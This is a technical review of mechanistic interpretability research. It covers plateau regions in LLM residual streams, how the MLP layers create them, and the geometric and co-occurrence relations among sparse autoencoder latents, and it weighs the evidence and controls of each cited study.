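In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Jett Janiak and colleagues found sharper boundaries in larger and longer-trained models. They tested Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. For each of 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, they gradually blended the first prompt's activation into the second's, just after the first layer. At each of 50 points, they measured how far the final activation had moved, as a fraction of the total distance. A sharp boundary appears as a steep jump in this distance. The jump stopped getting steeper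 earlier in training in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

A steeper average curve could mean that the boundaries had sharpened or that the model had developed more regions. To investigate, Janiak and colleagues plotted flat slices of activation space through three real activations and coloured each point by which of the three produced the most similar output. In the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, the colours blended smoothly. After training on up to 2.75 trillion tokens, the slices consisted of solid patches with sharp edges. In some slices, existing regions also appeared to have split.

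They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, so the earlier Gemma result may depend on the model version or the method.

Janiak and colleagues also suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning. They compared three similar and three dissimilar pairs of prompts, with the prompts in each pair differing only in the last word. In one dissimilar pair, the prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with "very" or "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, moving between dissimilar prompts produced two flat stretches separated by a jump. Moving between similar prompts, such as two about a cloud of "mist" or "dust", produced a nearly straight line. A larger analysis of prompt pairs gave similar results.

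However, the dissimilar endings also change which words can come next. The model's top prediction is "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in", so the regions could correspond to predictions rather than meanings. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because these models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts. That explanation fits regions based on predictions at least as well as regions based on meaning.

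More recent work links the regions to the language of the text, a broader property than the next word. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated activations in Llama 3.1 8B along directions leading from English to Chinese and from English to Greek. Each language's activations lay in a separate region of low sensitivity, and the English region was the largest.

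They then used the regions to steer the model from English to Chinese, choosing the strength of each push so that the activation landed at the least sensitive point of the neighbouring region. On ordinary web text, this left 6.6% of outputs clearly non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. This modest improvement shows that a region's location helps predict how the model will behave.

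### How the layers build a plateau

In the October 2025 study of GPT-2 Large, Matthew Shinkle and Heimersheim investigated where the plateaus come from and traced the blow-up to the MLPs. They blended the activations of two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and followed the blend through the model's 36 layers. Later layers sharpened the boundary less than early ones, but the effect was of the same kind throughout.

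The plateaus hardly changed when Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the attention outputs at their averages over the whole blend, although attention had also been a plausible cause. Attention assigns weights to earlier tokens with a softmax function, which saturates. Once one token's score is far above the rest, its weight stays close to 1 even if the score changes, which could easily produce a flat stretch followed by a jump.

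They then measured how sensitive each MLP was at every point of the blend, using the overall size of its Jacobian, here taken between coordinates rather than latents. The sensitivity peaked at the boundary, and the effect compounded from layer to layer, so a sharp boundary doesn't require a sharp threshold in any single layer. Suppose each layer multiplies small differences by 1.2 at the boundary and by 0.9 elsewhere. One layer then makes the boundary only a third more sensitive than its surroundings, but ten layers make it about 18 times as sensitive.

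The boundary doesn't come from a single neuron switching on. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that moderately more MLP neurons than usual switched on or off at the boundary. Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of such switches in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B along a path between two prompts that typically crosses only one boundary.

Normalisation isn't necessary for plateaus, but it may contribute to them in ordinary models. GPT-2 rescales the activation to a standard size before each MLP, so a change of fixed length has more effect when the activation is short. In GPT-2 Large, activations become shorter near the boundary, which makes the normalisation step more sensitive there. But the plateaus were almost identical in a version of the model without this step. Other researchers had made that version by removing normalisation from the trained model and then training it further,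 so its MLPs may have learned to produce the same effect.

These measurements locate the plateaus in the MLPs without explaining why the MLPs are least sensitive near real activations.

### Correcting features or staying near familiar activations

Heimersheim and Mendel attribute plateaus to error correction, which suppresses the slight changes that a random perturbation makes to many features. If the model corrects each feature separately, any small set of features at normal strengths should have a plateau, even if that combination never occurred in training.

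In a comment on their report, LawrenceC argued for the rival explanation, that the model is robust only near the kinds of activation it encountered in training. Putting different worked examples before the same exam question changes the activations slightly but not the right answer, so a model that performs well must respond similarly across such small variations. Nothing in training requires this around activations that no text produces. Heimersheim replied that this explains why a model should have plateaus but not how it produces them.

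An activation outside the usual distribution could lose its plateau for at least two reasons. It may be unusually short, in which case normalisation magnifies any perturbation. It may also put neurons that are firmly on or off for real activations near their thresholds, so that a small perturbation switches many of them. The first explanation is easy to check by giving the synthetic activations the same lengths as real ones, and the second by counting the neurons near their thresholds.

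| Starting point | Prediction if the model corrects each feature | Prediction if it is robust only near real activations | Result in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | Wide plateau | Wide plateau | Wide plateau |
| Reconstruction of a real activation | Wide plateau | Wide plateau | Plateau |
| Freely chosen latents at normal strengths | Wide plateau, if latents are features | Narrow plateau | Narrow plateau, but with borrowed strengths |
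| Covariance-matched random point | Narrow plateau | Narrow plateau | Narrow plateau |

The two explanations make different predictions only for the freely chosen latents, whose narrow plateaus favour robustness near real activations. Error correction could still be the right explanation if the latents aren't features, or if the borrowed strengths cause the narrow plateaus. For example, a latent that normally has a value of 20 might receive a value of 4, and if that is close to the threshold at which the model starts to respond to the feature, even a small perturbation could change the output.

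Finlayson and colleagues compared real activations with covariance-matched ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They rotated one activation towards another and measured how much a block of several layers stretched the path at each point. Two real activations usually had a barrier between them, a region of high sensitivity like the boundaries in GPT-2, whereas the change between two covariance-matched activations usually built up gradually. Barrier height alone distinguished the two kinds of pair with a score of 0.94 to 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5.

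The model also seems to move random activations towards more natural regions. In the middle layers, real activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer, while covariance-matched random ones often shrink. After several more layers, the random activations grow at nearly the same rate as real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, but it doesn't show that the model corrects individual features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found evidence for feature-specific error correction, but they accept that plateaus could instead come from a mechanism that returns activations to a lower-dimensional surface where real ones lie.

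None of these studies of larger models used activations built from latents. A good first experiment would test Heimersheim and Mendel's original prediction that a real activation should keep its plateau after a couple of latents are added or removed. Giglemiani and colleagues replaced all the latents at once, so it is unclear how many can change before the plateau disappears. The experiment could replace them one at a time, giving each new latent a typical strength and keeping the activation's length constant. If the model corrects each feature separately and the latents are features, the plateau should stay wide throughout. If the model is robust only near real activations, the plateau should narrow as the combination of latents becomes less like those produced by real text.

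## Other relations between latents: co-occurrence, opposite pairs and curves

Researchers have also looked for relations between latents on ordinary text, without building artificial activations. These relations can come from the model, the text, or the way the autoencoder divides up activation space. Most of the studies describe a pattern in the latents, but only some also intervene on the model to test whether its later layers use it.

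### What a list of features leaves out

In June 2024, Jake Mendel argued in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that a list of independent features would be an incomplete account of a model's activations even if autoencoders were perfect. His test of an explanation is whether someone who has only the explanation could build an activation space that works equally well. If the explanation gave every feature's meaning and the texts on which it is active, but described the directions only as a random, nearly perpendicular set, that person would assign directions at random. Mendel claims that a model could do less with the resulting space, because the relative positions of the real directions carry information. Adding the decoder's weights to the explanation would fix this, but he doesn't count a huge table of unexplained numbers as understanding.

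The days of the week show how position could help a model. If the seven directions lie in order around a circle in a plane, a linear map that sends Monday to Wednesday and Tuesday to Thursday also moves the other five days forward by two. The model has to learn each day separately if the directions are random and independent, because where the map sends Monday and Tuesday doesn't determine where it sends Friday.

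Mendel's main evidence is that GPT-2 small arranges the days of the week in order around a circle. He also cites two-dimensional maps of decoder directions, in which latents with related meanings lie close together, and *feature splitting*, in which one latent in a small autoencoder corresponds to several similar latents in a larger one.

A commenter objected that the cosine similarities between all pairs of features fully determine their arrangement, up to a rotation of the whole space. The circle could therefore be described as "just" a set of correlations, which a more careful version of the superposition theory might allow. But the commenter thought superposition makes the stronger claim that only the total interference a feature receives should matter, not which features it comes from. The evidence seems to contradict this, since related features are the ones that overlap.

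Mendel also doubts that latents must be the model's basic units. If sentences with similar meanings lie near one another in a space, sentences about boats will form one cluster and sentences about blue things another, even if the model never uses either cluster. Training a sparse autoencoder may resemble clustering, in which case an autoencoder could find readable, well-organised latents even though the space is really organised in some other way.

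### Latents that are active together

Two measures of co-occurrence recur in this work. Suppose two latents are each active in 10% of passages, and both are active in 5%. If they were independent, both would be active in only 1%. The *phi coefficient*, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, is (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.44. The *Jaccard similarity* is the number of passages where both latents are active divided by the number where at least one is, which is 5/15, or 0.33.

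Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether latents that are active in the same passages also point in similar directions in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They used an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and ran the model on 50,000 documents. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the latents by the phi coefficient of their co-occurrence, without using their decoder directions. When they split the latents into two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose.

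They then tested whether a latent's group is related to its decoder direction. First, they regrouped the latents by cosine similarity and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels. Second, they trained a linear classifier to predict a latent's group from its decoder direction. It beat a classifier trained on isotropic random directions by 74 standard deviations.

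So the relation is real, but these figures don't show how strong it is, because with 16,000 latents even a weak tendency can be many standard deviations from chance. Co-occurrence within blocks of 256 tokens also mostly reflects the topic of a passage. Neither test involves intervening on the model, and an autoencoder trained on a model with random layers and trained embeddings might pass both, because the words of a programming language appear together and probably have similar embeddings.

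Li and colleagues also looked for relations such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", where the difference between the first two directions should be parallel to the difference between the last two. Their first search among latents found mostly noise. They then showed that removing irrelevant dimensions, such as one that tracks word length, made the parallels much clearer, but they showed this for the model's activations on chosen word pairs, not for latents.

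Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) compared how often each pair of latents was active at the same token with the rate expected if the two were independent. In GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, many pairs occurred together less often than expected, and a few more often. Most latents belonged to no strong cluster.

Some of the clusters suggest that a latent's meaning depends on which others are active. In Gemma, one latent responds to the token "of" in "some of" and another responds to it in "all of". Both are active in phrases like "many of" and "almost all of", and the stronger the "all of" latent is relative to the other, the larger the quantity the phrase describes. At the first layer of GPT-2 small, one latent, in combination with the latents for individual days, indicates that the day's name has no space before it. When studied alone, it looks like a second detector for "Tuesday".

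However, Clarke and colleagues found these examples by searching through clusters for ones that made sense. Independence is also an easy baseline to beat, since words and topics in ordinary text are not independent. The study didn't change any activations, so its results show how latents combine to describe the text, but not whether the model combines them the same way.

They also found that latents with similar directions are not always active together. At Gemma's first layer, several latents for number words are often active together. The latent that responds most to "one" is rarely active with them, although its decoder direction is the closest to a direction that detects number words. The recipe for synthetic-structured activations doesn't allow for this difference between similarity and co-occurrence.

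### Opposite pairs

Most latents are active on a small fraction of tokens, but some are active on more than 10%. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that these *dense latents* tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. They gave each latent i a score based on its best match among all other latents j:

sᵢ = maxⱼ [cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)]

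Here w is a latent's encoder weight vector and d is its decoder direction. If two latents' encoder vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.97 and their decoder directions −0.96, the score is 0.93. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found no such pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and less active latents generally scored lower. The pattern appeared in two autoencoder designs and in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

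There are two latents because a latent's activation can't be negative, so each can describe the variable only on one side of zero. If the variable is 3 at one token and −3 at another, the autoencoder needs one latent for each sign. The split into two opposite latents therefore comes from the autoencoder, but the line they share may be a variable of the model.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training by removing the subspace these latents span from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then training a new autoencoder on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new autoencoder should have learned them too, but it learned almost none. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared. The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768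 latents.

This is good evidence that the activations contain signals present at a large share of tokens. The control matches the number of latents removed but not the variance removed, which is probably larger for the dense latents. The test also can't show that later layers use the signals, because it changes only the autoencoder's training data.

Some dense latents at layer 25 lie in a part of the residual stream that has little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Sun and colleagues found that removing the direction of some of these latents from the model's activations changed the uncertainty (entropy) of the next-token prediction much more than removing the direction of each of 50 randomly chosen latents typically did. The effect shrank when they held the model's final rescaling of the activation fixed, so the model seems to use these directions to adjust its confidence through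 the rescaling. But randomly chosen latents are mostly inactive, so removing their directions should do little anyway. A stricter control would remove random directions along which the activations have the same variance.

The other experiment tested pairs of latents in the middle layers whose meaning seems to change from text to text. In one document, one latent in a pair was active on facts about casinos and the other on the search for a buyer. In another document, one of the same two latents was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference. Sun and colleagues removed the pair's subspace while the model was writing, added one of the two directions back at twice its earlier strength in that text, and had a second language model judge which topic the continuation resembled.

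For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in the verdict were in the intended direction. The judge rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear for the highest-scoring pairs when the examples came from the same document, and 53 to 80% when they came from other documents. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register that tracks whatever the current topic is. If so, no fixed description of either latent would be complete. However, they did not compare these pushes with random directions, and they say they have explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

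### How latents cover a curve

A model could place the values of a continuous variable, such as age or temperature, along a curve, with similar values close together. An autoencoder can then *tile* the curve, covering it with latents that each respond to one stretch.

Suppose a model represents the numbers from 0 to 40 on a half circle of radius 1, and five latents have decoder directions 45 degrees apart. The table gives their cosine similarities.

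| Latent for | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 30 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 40 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

The similarity falls steadily with the distance between two numbers. To represent 15, the autoencoder can activate the latents for 10 and 20 at a strength of 0.54 each, which gives a point of length 1 halfway between them. Moving from 10 to 20 means lowering the latent for 10 while raising the latent for 20. If an experimenter only raises the latent for 10, the activation leaves the curve and the number doesn't change. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that this is one reason steering with single latents often works badly.

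For seven weekdays spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62, days two apart −0.22, and days three apart −0.90. Seven latents could also share a subspace without any order, for example if every pair were equally similar. Mendel therefore stresses that the interesting finding is the order of the days, not the similarity of their latents.

Joshua Engels and colleagues discovered the circles of weekdays and months in 2024. According to a co-author's comment on Mendel's post, they grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, rebuilt activations using only the latents in one group, and plotted the results. They found nothing interesting when they grouped latents by Jaccard similarity, but Clarke and colleagues later used that measure to find a ring of weekdays at the first layer of GPT-2 small.

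People searched by looking at plots, including those of 500 groups from GPT-2 small and about 2,000 from Mistral 7B. In Mistral, only the weekdays and months were clearly interesting. The search had no shuffled control, but their circular order is unlikely to be due to chance. Seven points placed at random around a circle fall in calendar order, in either direction, once in 360 cases, and twelve points do so once in about 20 million. Such groups were rare, which is evidence against most latents belonging to a simple curve, although the co-author notes that the method may have missed less obvious shapes.

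A circle could still just reflect the text, in which neighbouring months tend to appear in similar contexts. To test whether models compute with such circles, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they moved the activation from one day's position on the circle to another's, the models' answers changed accordingly. This supports the claim that the models compute with the circle. But Engels and colleagues fitted the circle directly to the models' activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the models use the individual latents that each cover part of it.

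*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of line breaks, gives a more complete account of how a model computes with such a curve. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track the number of characters in the current line. The model represents this count along a curve, which is covered by a family of latents, each active over a range of counts. Attention heads transform the curve so that the model can estimate how much room is left on the line. Gurnee and colleagues supported this account with interventions on the model and found character sequences that disrupt the count. The latents mark places on the curve, but explaining how the model compares the count with the line width requires knowing how those places are arranged.

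Curves also occur for less specialised concepts. Bhalla and colleagues found them for ages, temperatures, days and colours at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations in steps from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the related output words changed smoothly. Like Engels and colleagues, they didn't need an autoencoder for this, so an autoencoder can't have created the relation between the values.

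### When the dictionary grows

Relations that appear only among latents are harder to trust, because the latents depend on dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, so two are active on a blue square. A larger one can learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger set, even though the model has only six features.

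If the six features are perpendicular and equally strong, the change of dictionary also changes the relations:

| Pair of latents | Cosine similarity | Active together |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" and "square", small dictionary | 0 | On every blue square |
| "Blue square" and "blue circle", large dictionary | 0.5 | Never |

The model is the same in both cases, but the latents in the first pair are perpendicular and often occur together, while those in the second pair are similar and never occur together. Someone who studied only the large dictionary might conclude that the model groups its blue shapes in a meaningful way, when the latents are similar because each one combines two independent features.

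Leask and colleagues looked for this effect in eight autoencoders at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each. They added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they carried new information. One of these responds to "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller autoencoder has a similarity of only about 0.3. Latents above the threshold tended to increase the error by duplicating information, unless they replaced their counterparts. Some of them resembled several latents in the smaller autoencoder, as would be expected if they combined those latents.

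They then trained a second autoencoder, called a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE describes each direction as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein has parts that include science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

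The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Four fixed random directions, each the best match out of 2,304, would account for only about 8% of a direction's squared length, according to the rough calculation used above for frozen decoders. Training the dictionary would raise this figure somewhat, but the latents evidently share parts more than random directions would.

Latents could share parts for two reasons. The autoencoder may have combined separate features for science, fame and Germany into one latent because this made its description sparser. Or the model may have a separate Einstein feature and place it near those other directions because they are useful in similar contexts, as Mendel's argument suggests. Reconstruction error and the descriptions of latents can't distinguish between these explanations, and Leask and colleagues didn't test how the model responds.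 One could remove the shared parts from the Einstein direction and push the model along what remains. If this affected what the model writes about Einstein more than an equally long push along a random direction with the same variance, the latent would contain something beyond the shared parts.

A relation between latents could depend on the autoencoder's size, and repeating the measurement on another autoencoder of the same size would not reveal this. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents have a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 in another autoencoder of equal size, so such a relation could still be highly reproducible. Clarke and colleagues found that co-occurrence clusters became smaller as the dictionary grew. They acknowledge that the latents for "red" and "circle" may form a cluster only because the autoencoder has too few latents to include one for "red circle".

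Bhalla and colleagues interpret the same instability more favourably. If a concept lies on a curve, many different sets of latents can describe it equally well, so the curve can be a property of the model even if the choice of latents is arbitrary. With ten latents on the half circle instead of five, neighbours would be 20 degrees apart and their similarity would rise from 0.71 to 0.94, but the curve would be the same.

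Their theory also shows why such a curve can be hard to find from latents. An autoencoder can *tile* the curve, so that latents for distant values are never active together, or *capture* it with a few latents that span its whole subspace and are active together at every point. On artificial data with known curves, 512 latents captured the curves best when about four were active at a time. Unrelated curves had to share latents when fewer were active, and many redundant latents were active at each point when the number was higher. According to Bhalla and colleagues, real autoencoders mix tiling and capture, so the curve is seldom visible in any one latent.

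Cosine similarity alone can miss a tiled curve as well. In the half-circle example, the latents for 0 and 20 are perpendicular even though they describe the same variable. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted an *Ising model*, borrowed from physics, to the record of which latents are active. It makes the probability of a combination proportional to

exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where sᵢ records whether latent i is active, hᵢ reflects how often it is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j attract or exclude each other once the model has accounted for the rest. Exclusion is informative here because two tiles of the same curve avoid each other more than unrelated latents do. On the artificial data, the groups of latents with strong values of J matched the true curves. But the latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" exclude each other too, and they come from two independent features,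 so a group found this way still needs an intervention on the model before one can say that the model uses it.
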